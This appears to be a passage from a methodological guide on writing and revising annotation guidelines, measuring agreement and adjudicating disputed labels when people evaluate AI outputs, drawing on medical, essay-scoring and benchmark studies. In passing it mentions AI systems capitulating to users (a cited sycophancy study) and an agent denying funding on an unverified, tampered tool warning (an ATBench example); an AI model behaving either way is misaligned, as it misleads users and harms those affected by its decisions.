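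One annotator used "synthesis and reframing" 16 times and the other used it 36 times. A difference that large suggests that two people have drawn a boundary in different places. But in the pilot table, A gave 20 answers a 1 and B gave 18, so the totals alone would not have revealed the problem.

The pairs of labels that annotators chose help to locate the fault. In 31 of the 74 disagreements (over 40%), one annotator chose data provision and the other chose synthesis (13 samples), concept definition (nine) or factual correction (nine). This is understandable, because almost any useful remark provides some data.

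A revised guideline could reserve data provision for information that is new to the conversation and fits no narrower category. If three colleagues have each mentioned a price and the model points out that the total exceeds their budget, that would be synthesis. Adding a price that nobody has mentioned would be data provision. Merging the two categories would settle 13 disagreements, but the annotators would still agree on only about half of the samples.

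Mendi and Bent conclude that people cannot apply the five categories reliably. GPT-5, which classified the same samples, agreed more with each annotator (0.42 and 0.53) than the two annotators agreed with each other. That does not make its labels correct, because no one had established where the boundaries between the categories should be.

### Recording the rule that an annotator applied

Annotators can also give an item the same label while disagreeing about which rules apply to it. To reveal such disagreements, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that annotators record which written rules apply to an item instead of choosing its final label. The researchers decide in advance which label each rule leads to, and a program assigns the label. In the finance example, an annotator would select "a factual statement is wrong, but correcting it leaves the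 advice unchanged", and the program would enter a 1.

In an experiment first reported in 2024, Ruggeri and colleagues had two pairs of annotators use 12 rules to judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair chose labels in the usual way, and the other pair chose rules. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels on the two halves of the material was 0.54 and 0.62 for the first pair, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the second. The second pair agreed less on the rules than on the labels, with alphas of 0.29 and 0.39 for the rules.

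The second pair chose different rules for 115 sentences. In 66 of these cases, the rules led to the same label, so they would have counted as agreement in an ordinary pilot. Some of these differences are harmless, because a sentence can be subjective for two reasons at once. In eight of the 66, one annotator had chosen all of the other's rules and added more. Other differences could lead to different labels later, for instance if a revision changes one of the rules.

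The annotators who chose labels said they relied partly on their own criteria and consulted the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. The others had to consult it every time and took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60.

In the previous section's pilot routine, annotators give both a label and a reason that names the rule. Ruggeri and colleagues object to recording both, because an annotator can choose the label first and then look for a rule to justify it. Hiding the labels, as their method does, makes this harder, but annotators can still do it when the rules make the label obvious, as in the finance example. Because their method takes extra time, it seems sensible to use it for a pilot or for a dimension whose agreement has stopped improving, and to return to ordinary labels for the full set.

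### How much does a revised guideline help?

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared revised guidelines with "one-shot" guidelines, which nobody had tested and rewritten. They used six tasks from management research, such as sorting business proposals and identifying what customers wanted in service conversations. For each task, three research assistants labelled a sample separately, discussed their disagreements in recorded meetings and revised the guideline. They repeated this until their first labels on new items reached the target kappa of 0.5.

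GPT-4o then labelled the material with each version of the guideline. It agreed more with the assistants' majority labels when using the revised version on all six tasks, with kappa higher by 0.1 to 0.5. The gains were largest on the two tasks with customer-service conversations, where kappa was below 0.1 with the one-shot guidelines.

The comparison is biased towards the revised guidelines because the assistants used them to produce the reference labels. If an original guideline had defined a category clearly but differently, GPT-4o would have scored lower for following it. The results therefore show that the revised text conveyed the assistants' interpretation better, which is useful, but not that the interpretation itself was better.

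The finished guidelines did not convey everything. Cheng and colleagues gave them to three new assistants who had not helped revise them, and these assistants agreed with one another less than the original three did on every task. For customers' intentions, the average kappa was 0.23 among the new assistants and 0.61 among the original ones.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also tested a clearer version of a codebook that had left too much open to interpretation, using texts from political science. With the clearer version, people agreed more with one another and with language models that followed the same codebook. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unclear rules and unclear texts cause disagreement among both people and models.

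Their study also suggests a way to find items for the next revision. When 13 language models applied the same instructions as the human coders, the models disagreed most on the texts that the coders had disagreed on. A team could run several models over thousands of unlabelled items and send people the ones on which the models disagree. It should also include some on which the models agree, since the models may all make the same mistake.

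### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

Some disagreement may remain whatever the guideline says. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one AI answer with one of the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria, and a physician records whether the answer meets the criterion. About 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

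Overall, 77% of the judgements were "met". Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%, so their agreement corrected for chance is roughly 1 − 0.225 / 0.354, or 0.36.

The researchers divided the variance in the labels into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
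| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Case and remainder | 81.8% | Everything specific to a case, together with random inconsistency |

The last two sources share one figure because no physician judged the same case twice. Without repeat judgements, we can't separate a physician's settled opinion about a particular answer from a choice they might have made differently the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

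The 81.8% also includes real differences between answers, since some clearly meet a criterion and others clearly do not, which adds variance even when both physicians agree. With two labels per case, disagreement on 22.5% of cases produces a variance of about 0.225 / 2, or 0.11, which is about 62% of the total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, about a fifth of the total variance (81.8% minus 62%) comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

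A second analysis examined what predicts whether physicians disagree. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so retraining a few harsh or lenient graders would have achieved almost nothing. No pair of medical specialties differed reliably. The wording of the criteria had a very small effect, and physicians disagreed more on criteria that contained more value judgements.

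Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, and which involved questions that medicine has not settled. Disagreement was 28.0% on cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% on cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% on cases with no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree about advice to a patient whose circumstances they don't know than about an answer to an unsettled medical question.

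These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates their practical importance. The marked set contains 8,526 cases, with an overall disagreement rate of 19%. If the 3,420 cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had the same 13.2% rate as the clear ones, the overall rate would fall to 13%. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody has supplied the missing information and measured the change.

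Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the limit on agreement. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that bringing the worst of these criteria up to the standard of the best would remove little disagreement. The criterion's share of the variance measures how much the 34 criteria differ from one another. If they all lacked a rule for requirements that an answer partly meets, for example, that share could be tiny even though adding the rule would improve every criterion. To find out whether rewriting the criteria would raise the limit, physicians would have to judge new cases with both the old and new versions.

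A team that has already clarified its rules can use the same kind of analysis to decide what to do next. If disagreement is concentrated on a few criteria, the team should rewrite those. If disagreement is spread evenly across the criteria, supplying context and collecting repeat labels are more promising than making more small changes to the wording.

### Rules that fit only the pilot

Nine disagreements are a small basis for a rule. After reading the credit-card answer, a team could decide that a wrong interest figure never lowers accuracy below 1. The rule gives the right score for that answer, but under it, understating a mortgage rate could not lower accuracy below 1 either, even if the error persuaded someone to borrow more than they can repay.

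One precaution is to write the rule without mentioning the item that prompted it, then look for several other items it applies to and at least one it should exclude. If nobody can find other items it applies to, the original item can become an anchor example and the general definition can stay as it was. The decisive test is the next pilot round, with new items, as in Cheng and colleagues' procedure.

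*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping a log of the date, version and agreement figures for every round. The log should also give the reason for each change and the items that prompted it. If a rule later causes problems, the team can see whether it came from a professional standard or from one awkward answer.

### A guideline too long to use

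If every disagreement leads to a new paragraph, the guideline soon becomes too long for anyone to remember. Harvey and colleagues list the conflict between completeness and readability among the main decisions in designing a task. Cheng and colleagues argue that people need concise instructions to stay attentive, while language models do best with detailed ones that cover unusual cases. A long guideline may therefore work well for an AI judge but badly for the people whose labels are meant to check it.

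Revisions should replace existing sentences where possible. For example, the new accuracy definition replaces "accurate" and "mostly accurate" rather than adding a list of exceptions below them. Teams can also remove rules that no annotator has cited for several rounds, unless they cover something rare and dangerous. The definitions and most common rules should fit on a page or two, with unusual cases in an appendix that annotators can search.

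### Agreement at the expense of the task

The quickest way to raise agreement is to remove a distinction that annotators find difficult. Merging scores 1 and 2 in the pilot would raise raw agreement from 70% to 88% without anyone judging an answer more carefully, and the team could no longer tell a flawless answer from one with a wrong figure. That loss may not matter if the project only needs to reject answers that lead to bad advice, but if it compares two good systems, this distinction may be the main thing it needs to measure.

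Narrowing the task can have a similar effect. In the enthymeme project, Krippendorff's alpha for three annotators rose from 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third, with the sharpest rise after the researchers restricted the task to controversial content. The restriction suited a study of controversial politics, but the higher figure does not measure how well people would agree on the excluded material.

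A default rule for doubtful cases can also bias the results. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) used a rubric that distinguished principled changes in an AI system's position from capitulation to the user. In a pilot with 30 conversations, agreement on this distinction was below the target of 0.7. The researchers then required a direct quotation as evidence for "principled", made "capitulation" the default for ambiguous cases, and added a category for mixed cases that leaned towards capitulation. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one AI system and 0.72 for another, but the new rubric deliberately made it harder to label a change principled. The researchers settled these rules before labelling the full set and also published the original labels, so readers can check how much the revision affected the findings.

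Nakamura and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a researcher replaces a judgement with a mechanical rule such as counting a keyword. Under such a rule, an AI answer could earn full marks for safety by containing the words "see a doctor", even if it advised the user to wait a month before going.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most, at 30.0%, on the group of cases that tests whether an AI system seeks missing context. Adding the patient's age and medicines to those conversations would probably help physicians agree, but would remove the system's need to ask. A better revision would leave the conversations incomplete and specify which questions the system has to ask before it gives advice. If physicians still disagree about some answers, the team should keep those answers in the set and report agreement on them separately.

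## How are the remaining disagreements adjudicated?

Even a well-revised guideline leaves some disputed items. Different adjudication methods can produce different gold labels from the same disagreements, so a team should choose its method before it can see which model would benefit.

### How the rule can change the result

Suppose two annotators judge 100 responses from Model X as pass or fail. They agree that 60 pass and 20 fail, and disagree on the other 20. The model's pass rate is 60% if a response needs two passes and 80% if it needs only one. If a third person decides the disputed responses, the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

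The same annotators judge 100 responses from Model Y. Both pass 66, both fail 28, and they disagree on only six.

| Rule for disputed responses | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail them all | 60% | 66% | Y |
| A third person passes half of them | 70% | 69% | X |
| Pass them all | 80% | 72% | X |

If the third person passes the same share of both models' disputed responses, Model X leads whenever that share is above 43%. With 100 responses per model, leads of this size could be due to chance. Labelling 1,000 would reduce the role of chance, but if the proportions stayed the same, the strictest and most lenient rules would still rank the models in opposite orders.

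The rule for settling disagreements can change how many essays fail. *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) used data from Pennsylvania, where more than 1,500 students wrote four essays each and two separate teams scored every essay. When an essay needed a pass from two scorers, 33% of essays failed with both teams. That fell to 26% when a third scorer settled split decisions and to 18% when one pass was enough. Under each rule, the teams reached opposite verdicts on 13% to 18% of the essays.

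### A third expert

One method is to show a third expert the item, both labels and the annotators' reasons. The expert checks the reasons against the guideline, chooses a label and writes down why. This saves time. If one annotator has noticed a wrong dose in the eighth paragraph, the expert does not have to find it again. However, the expert may accept a reason that is persuasive but wrong.

Cecil and Freedman (2026) point out this risk in *Beyond Majority Vote*, their study of factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts judged a section of an answer, read comments from earlier annotators and from GPT-5, and then revised their judgement. Some who had found no error reported one after reading the comments. They may have recognised a real error they had missed, or the comments may have led them to report an error that wasn't there.

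Breast screening provides some evidence that seeing an earlier decision sways people. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data from England, second readers recalled 74.7% of the women whom the first reader had recalled, but only 69.8% when they could not see the first decision. Differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap.

The third expert can instead label the item blind, ideally mixed with undisputed items so that nothing marks it as difficult. Software from the testing company Pearson has a setting that gives every response a third score in this way. On a pass/fail scale, a blind third label always settles the dispute, which amounts to a majority vote among three people. On a 0/1/2 scale, it may leave the dispute unsettled, because the expert may give a 2 when the annotators gave a 0 and a 1. The expert may also overlook a key fact that one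 of the annotators found.

A team can combine the two methods by having the expert label blind, read the reasons, and then keep or change the label. It should record both the blind label and the final one so that someone can check whether the changes were justified.

The expert also needs to work under the same conditions as the annotators. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, a seventh annotator adjudicated 823 of 2,598 responses, following the same order of steps as the original annotators and receiving information at the same stages. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist used the same records and cut-off date as the annotators. If the haematologist abstained, the researchers excluded the question. This avoids arbitrary labels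 but probably makes the remaining questions easier.

A different expert might have made a different decision. Cecil and Freedman gave some sections to two adjudicators. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 sections, and pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203. The medical experts' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, because they found errors in nearly every section and agreed that only two sections were correct.

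### Discussion until consensus

In a consensus procedure, several experts label the items alone, read one another's reasons for the disputed ones, and relabel until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested this with photographs of the retina, which three specialists graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. Working alone, each specialist detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that their later consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote on their first grades detected 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

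The comparison treats the consensus as correct, so it cannot show that the discussion reached the right answers. A test of an automatic grader provides some indirect evidence that it did. When Krause and colleagues used the consensus labels, sharper images raised the grader's score for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Sharper images barely improved the score with the majority-vote labels, probably because the majority had missed tiny lesions that are visible only in sharper images.

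The discussion also showed that some specialists had counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters away as a reason to refer a patient, although the protocol set the limit at one. The team then reassessed every image this could have affected. When a dispute about AI outputs leads to a new rule, the earlier items need the same recheck.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time, and the most senior or most stubborn person may win. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, made it harder for one person to dominate by having radiologists comment on a website without knowing who else was on their panel. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements. A team also needs a backup for disputes that never reach consensus. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, a senior researcher decided whenever two annotators could not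 agree after talking.

Ahmadi's *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* reports that earlier research on settling language exam scores by discussion had inconsistent results. In Ahmadi's own study of five Iranian raters, discussion helped them understand and apply the scoring criteria, which suggests that it may be more useful during training.

### Votes, panels and fixed rules

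A majority vote needs no meeting, but it overrules anyone who notices something two others missed. It can also produce no winner when there are more than two options. In one stage of the *SafeTutors* project, all three annotators chose different labels for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and the senior researcher had to decide.

A fixed rule, such as taking the more severe label, needs only the labels the team already has, but it pushes every disputed item in the same direction. Suppose three annotators each miss 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would miss 10.4% of the dangerous answers and wrongly fail 0.7% of the safe ones. If one annotator's fail were enough to fail an answer, the group would miss only 0.8% of the dangerous answers but wrongly fail 14.3% of the safe ones.

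Breast screening shows this trade-off with real outcomes, because later tests reveal which women had cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings. Recalling a woman whenever either of two radiologists wanted to found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms than relying on the first radiologist alone. A similar rule could suit a team that wants to catch dangerous medical advice before releasing a system, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often the system gives such advice.

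A larger panel makes the result depend less on one person, but it costs more and can still be wrong. *Independent Double Reading of Screening* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) examined 183 mammograms that a panel reviewed after two readers disagreed about them. Referring all 183 women for further tests would have raised the number of cancers found at repeat screenings from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000, so the panel had dismissed some cancers.

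Duggan and colleagues compared several methods on the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels, with three radiologists for each image, looked for six kinds of abnormality. The table shows how well the panels' final labels agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The first column compares one radiologist from each panel.

| Finding | One radiologist | Majority vote | Any radiologist is enough | Discussion |
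|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Clouded area of lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best method depends on why people disagree. Radiologists can easily miss a subtle fracture, but it is hard to deny once someone points it out, so accepting any one radiologist's finding worked as well as discussion and took less time. For fluid in the lungs, the radiologists disagreed about how much was enough to count, and discussion helped most. For clouded areas, they saw the same patch but disagreed about what it was. A majority vote worked as well as discussion, while accepting any one radiologist's finding was no better than relying on a single radiologist.

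By analogy, one annotator's report of a forbidden promise in financial advice could be enough to fail the answer, if someone confirms the quotation. A dispute over whether a warning is prominent enough would benefit more from discussion. These figures measure only reliability, which discussion does not guarantee. In one case of suspected collapsed lung, the two panels discussed the image and came to opposite conclusions.

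### Which items need adjudication?

Adjudicating every small difference can be a poor use of money. In Hill's essay data, sending an essay to a third scorer after any disagreement on any of five traits meant rereading 79% of the essays, but it reduced the share that passed with one team and failed with the other only from 14.0% to 13.3%. Judging students on three essays instead of one reduced the disagreement between teams to 8–9%, whichever rule Hill applied. A team that only wants to compare models may gain more from labelling additional responses than from perfecting each label. A team that needs reliable gold labels for individual items, such as to test an AI judge, has a stronger reason to adjudicate.

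Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. Cecil and Freedman's annotators examined 1,741 sections that contained factual claims. They agreed unanimously on 77% of them, but reported an error in only six of those. GPT-5 flagged hundreds of sections as containing errors when no annotator had found any. When the researchers treated only unanimous human labels as correct, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. When they added the adjudicators' decisions, 90% did.

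The 90% is probably too favourable to GPT-5, because the adjudicators had read its comments and used a broader definition of an error than the original annotators did. For example, the original annotators did not have to verify references, while the medical adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. Even a much lower figure, though, would mean that the annotators had agreed on many wrong labels. A team can check for this by mixing a random sample of undisputed items into the adjudicator's work.

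If only some items have two labels, adjudication can correct only those. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* argues that this is unfair to test takers because their responses are treated unequally. A comparison of models has the same problem unless the team double-labels an equal, randomly chosen share of each model's responses.

### One label or a distribution?

All of these methods end with one label for each item, and researchers disagree about whether that should always be the aim. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which annotators apply a written standard whatever they personally believe, from *descriptive* annotation, in which they label according to their own beliefs and researchers keep the differences.

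The best argument for a single label is that many projects need to know whether an output meets a particular standard. A social media company has to decide whether a post breaks its policy, even if its moderators disagree about whether the post is offensive. If two moderators give different answers, one has misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear. Röttger and colleagues add that a written standard shows which belief was chosen, so other people can challenge it.

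To test how far a guideline can override personal opinion, researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that had a detailed guideline. People can therefore apply a shared standard to a divisive subject if the standard is detailed enough.

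The best argument for keeping a distribution of labels is that some questions have no single correct answer. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate online comments as toxic. If these groups are a minority of the annotators, a majority vote can remove their view from many items, and the final labels won't show that anyone disagreed.

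Forcing agreement can also distort what the labels measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers who wanted high agreement on violence in television programmes ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Kraus and Kroll suggest that whether to resolve a disagreement or keep it should depend on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so a disagreement is a mistake. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so a disagreement may be worth keeping. Classifying an ambiguous picture falls in between. A guideline for AI outputs can make this choice separately for each dimension. It needs one label for whether an advisor guaranteed a return, but may need a distribution of labels for whether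 a joke is offensive.

A distribution of judgments is informative only if the differences between annotators are stable, and measuring it takes many annotators. If 90% of experts would pass a response, two experts chosen at random would disagree about it 18% of the time, so a split between two experts is weak evidence of how divided the profession is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates that a dataset on the safety of conversations needs 40 or 100 raters per item, depending on how the analysis accounts for individual raters, and few projects could pay that many physicians.

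An option that takes less work is to let annotators select every score they consider reasonable, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes. An annotator who would accept either a 1 or a 2 can then select both. If the other annotator selects only 2, they don't really disagree, although requiring a single score from each could have made it look as if they did.

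### Two ways to handle persistent disagreement

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (October 2026), Ke, Wang and colleagues kept the disagreements that remained after they revised their guideline. They built seven datasets of 1,500 items each, on subjects such as medical privacy and online shopping. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the researchers answered their questions and clarified the guideline. Five of the ten then labelled each item without seeing anyone else's labels, and the researchers kept all five labels.

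Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 for judging the privacy of medical information to 0.84 for classifying billing situations. The five annotators all chose different labels for only about 1% of items. Ke and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement as a sign that the tasks are difficult. Some of it could still be carelessness, and having the same people label items again would help reveal that.

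Ke and colleagues count an AI system's label as correct if at least two of the five people chose it. This avoids penalising the system for a reasonable minority view, but when people split 3–2 on a yes/no item, either answer counts as correct. The system's accuracy therefore depends partly on how often people disagree. It therefore helps that the researchers also measure how closely the system's labels agree with the full set of human labels.

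Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert interviews, requires a single label even when experts disagree deeply, according to Goldfarb and colleagues. A senior expert decides ordinary disputes. If a standard keeps causing disputes, the team revises it. If the experts understand the standard but still disagree for good reasons, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group of experts considers the item under the same guidelines. If that group cannot agree either, a majority vote decides.

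The vote gives the company a label for calibrating its AI judge, but it does not show that the losing side was wrong. Once the label enters the gold set, a 5–4 decision looks the same as a unanimous one. If the company kept the vote count, it could report the judge's performance on contested items separately.

### What to keep

Whichever method a team chooses, it should keep four things:

- every annotator's original label, under an anonymous identifier;
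- the reason for each label, including the rule that the annotator applied;
- the adjudicator's decision and reason, with a note of whether the adjudicator saw the earlier labels;
- the agreement between the original annotators, computed before adjudication.

It also helps to record how much each disagreement matters, because two projects could have the same kappa even though nearly all the disagreements in one are trivial and many in the other are dangerous. In the blood cancer study, the haematologist separated disagreements that would change a patient's treatment from those that would not.

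Teams should save the original labels as annotators enter them, because reconstructing them later is less reliable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, comes with a public table of 8,024 rows of human labels. The table preserves both annotators' labels wherever a log recorded a disagreement. Elsewhere, the researchers assumed both annotators had chosen the final label. Anyone can recalculate the survey's kappa of 0.87 from this table, but any unlogged disagreement would count as agreement.

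Readers who have the original labels can also apply a different adjudication rule. They could see that Model X's pass rate lies between 60% and 80% and Model Y's between 66% and 72%, so the ranking depends on how the team treated the disputed responses.

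## Does the guideline work for people who did not write it, and on new material?

Annotators who take part in the pilots remember how the group settled difficult items, but most people who use the guideline later will have only the written text.

Krippendorff therefore limits who may supply the data for a reliability figure. Annotators must work from identical written instructions, "and only these", and have qualifications common enough that other people could replace them. If they receive training, another team must be able to repeat it. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* similarly distinguishes the dependability of coders on one team from the replicability of an instrument across teams. It warns that a statistic for the first alone can create an illusion of rigour. The warning seems too harsh for a pilot, where agreement within the team helps to locate faults, but it is fair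 for a published figure meant to reassure other users.

### Setting up the test

The team recruits at least two newcomers with the same professional background as the original annotators. If physicians developed a guideline and students test it, low agreement could mean that the text is unclear or that the students don't know enough medicine. The newcomers receive only the finished guideline and, if the project normally trains its annotators, the same training, provided it is written or recorded so that later users can have it too. As in the pilot, a coordinator records their questions without answering them.

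The items must again be new, and everyone labels them blind and without discussion. The original annotators should label the same items as the newcomers, because otherwise a difference between the two pairs could come from the items. The adjudicator decides the gold labels without seeing the newcomers' labels.

The 100 to 200 items suggested for a final pilot are a better target here too than a fixed share of the data, such as 10%. The precision of an agreement figure depends on the number of items and hardly at all on the share, and 10% gives 30 items in a project with 300 but 500 in a project with 5,000.

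If the result leads to a revision, the next test needs different newcomers, because the first pair know which sentences caused trouble and may have heard the authors explain them.

### Agreeing with each other and with the gold labels

Suppose a guideline passes a medical answer if it "tells the user when to seek care". Its writers decided at a meeting that an answer must name a symptom or a time limit, so "see a doctor if you are worried" was not enough, but nobody added this to the text. By the writers' standard, 40 of 100 new answers pass. Two new annotators accept any mention of a doctor, so each passes those 40 answers and 30 others. They disagree with each other on only four of the 100.

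| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| C with D | 96% | 0.90 |
| C with the gold labels | 70% | 0.44 |
| D with the gold labels | 70% | 0.44 |

The newcomers consistently apply a different rule from the one behind the gold labels. A team that computed only the first row would miss this and conclude that its guideline worked perfectly.

Comparing the rows also helps to explain the errors. If C's and D's errors had been random, independent slips, they would have agreed with each other on only about 58% of the answers (0.7² + 0.3²). They agreed on 96%, which means that they share an interpretation. If each newcomer had instead matched the gold labels on 90% of the answers and they had agreed with each other on about 82%, independent slips would be enough to explain the errors, and rewriting the rule would probably not help much.

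The newcomers' interpretation may be the natural meaning of the sentence. If so, a domain expert has to decide whether to change the sentence or the gold labels.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports only how often annotators matched the gold labels. The benchmark contains 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has one main label for where the risk came from (8 options), one for how the agent failed (14) and one for the resulting harm (10). Three graduate students with experience in agent safety research separately labelled 50 unsafe records, using the complete definitions and rules. On average, they matched the gold label on 84.7% of records for risk source, 84.7% for harm and 67.3% for failure mode.

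The appendix calls this inter-annotator agreement, but each figure compares one student with the gold labels, so we know little about how often the students agreed with each other. For the failure mode, one student matched 35 of the 50 gold labels and another matched 36, which means the two could have agreed on anywhere from 21 to 49 records. If the true number is near 49, the students shared an interpretation that differs from the benchmark's, whereas if it is near 21, they each had to guess what the definitions meant.

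One of the printed examples suggests why failure modes were harder. An agent checks a company that has applied for funding, and a tool returns a false fraud warning along with a note that someone has modified the data. The agent denies the funding without verifying anything. The gold label is "provide inaccurate, misleading, or unverified information", but another label on the list, "failure to validate tool outputs", fits at least as well. Under the guideline, annotators must choose the label most central to the chain of events, and two careful people could easily disagree about which one that is.

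How the gold labels were made could also lower the match. A program first chose a risk, a failure and a harm, and language models then wrote a record to fit them. Human reviewers later corrected at least one of these labels in 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The rest kept the program's original labels, so the students were partly trying to recover labels that the finished record may not have made clear.

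### The newcomers in the investment study

Gong and colleagues ran their generality check on both of their rubrics, one for simulated investors and one for AI advisors. For each rubric, they report the agreement of two original annotators and of two people who had not helped to develop the guideline:

| Dimension | Original pair | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's logic | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Investor's realism | 0.71 | 0.78 |
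| Advisor's compliance | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Advisor's accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Advisor's personalisation | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The first column is quadratic weighted kappa, but the paper does not name the statistic in the second. It would be surprising if people who had only read the guideline really applied the logic rubric more consistently than those who had helped to refine it. The newcomers labelled 30 conversations for logic and realism. If 0.90 means that they chose the same score for 27 of the 30, it is not comparable with the original pair's kappa, and its 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 0.74 to 0.97.

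The second column is probably not raw agreement, though. Its realism figure is 0.78, but matching on 23 of 30 conversations would give 0.77 and matching on 24 would give 0.80. Quadratic weighted kappa is the most likely alternative, since the rest of the appendix uses it.

In that case, very few disagreements separate the two pairs. If the three scores were equally common, each one-point disagreement among 30 conversations would lower quadratic weighted kappa by 0.025, and each two-point disagreement would lower it by 0.10. The newcomers' 0.90 would then correspond to four one-point disagreements, or to one conversation that one person scored 0 and the other scored 2. One more two-point disagreement would have lowered it to 0.80. The higher figures for logic and realism are therefore weak evidence that agreement improved, but they give some reassurance that it did not fall sharply.

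The lower figure for personalisation needs the same caution. The paper does not state how many conversations the newcomers scored for the advisor's dimensions. If they scored 30 and the scores were evenly spread, about eight extra near misses or two extra two-point disagreements would account for the fall from 0.93 to 0.74.

The wording of the rubric makes a real fall plausible. A fact about the user counts towards personalisation only if it changes the plan. Advice that just inserts the user's numbers into a template scores 1. If an advisor writes, "You are 65% invested, so I suggest selling in two stages," the annotator has to decide whether the advisor would have suggested two stages to anyone. The original pair had several rounds to develop a shared sense of this, whereas the newcomers had the definition and two printed examples, one scoring 2 and the other 0.

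The compliance gate may inflate the 0.74, because the newcomers automatically agree on personalisation whenever they both fail an advisor. They probably agreed less on the advice that passed, where they had to judge personalisation themselves.

Gong and colleagues do not report how often the newcomers matched the adjudicated labels, so it is unclear whether the newcomers applied the logic rubric as intended or shared a simpler rule, such as giving a 0 whenever any number was wrong. If their 30 conversations came from the 300 that already had adjudicated labels for logic and realism, comparing the two sets of labels would require no further labelling.

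### News answers and software failures

Goldfarb and colleagues tested Forum AI's standards for news answers on more items. Two domain experts who had not helped to develop the standards for sources labelled about 230 sources that the company used to adjust its AI judge, and about 150 held-out ones. Two experts also labelled whole answers for neutrality, and for the direction of any political lean if the answer was not neutral. The paper does not say as explicitly that these raters were new to the standards. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with 95% intervals:

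| Standard | Items used to adjust the judge | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) |
| State control of the source | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) |
| Neutrality | 0.79 (0.66–0.90) | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) |
| Political lean | 0.68 (0.55–0.80) | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) |

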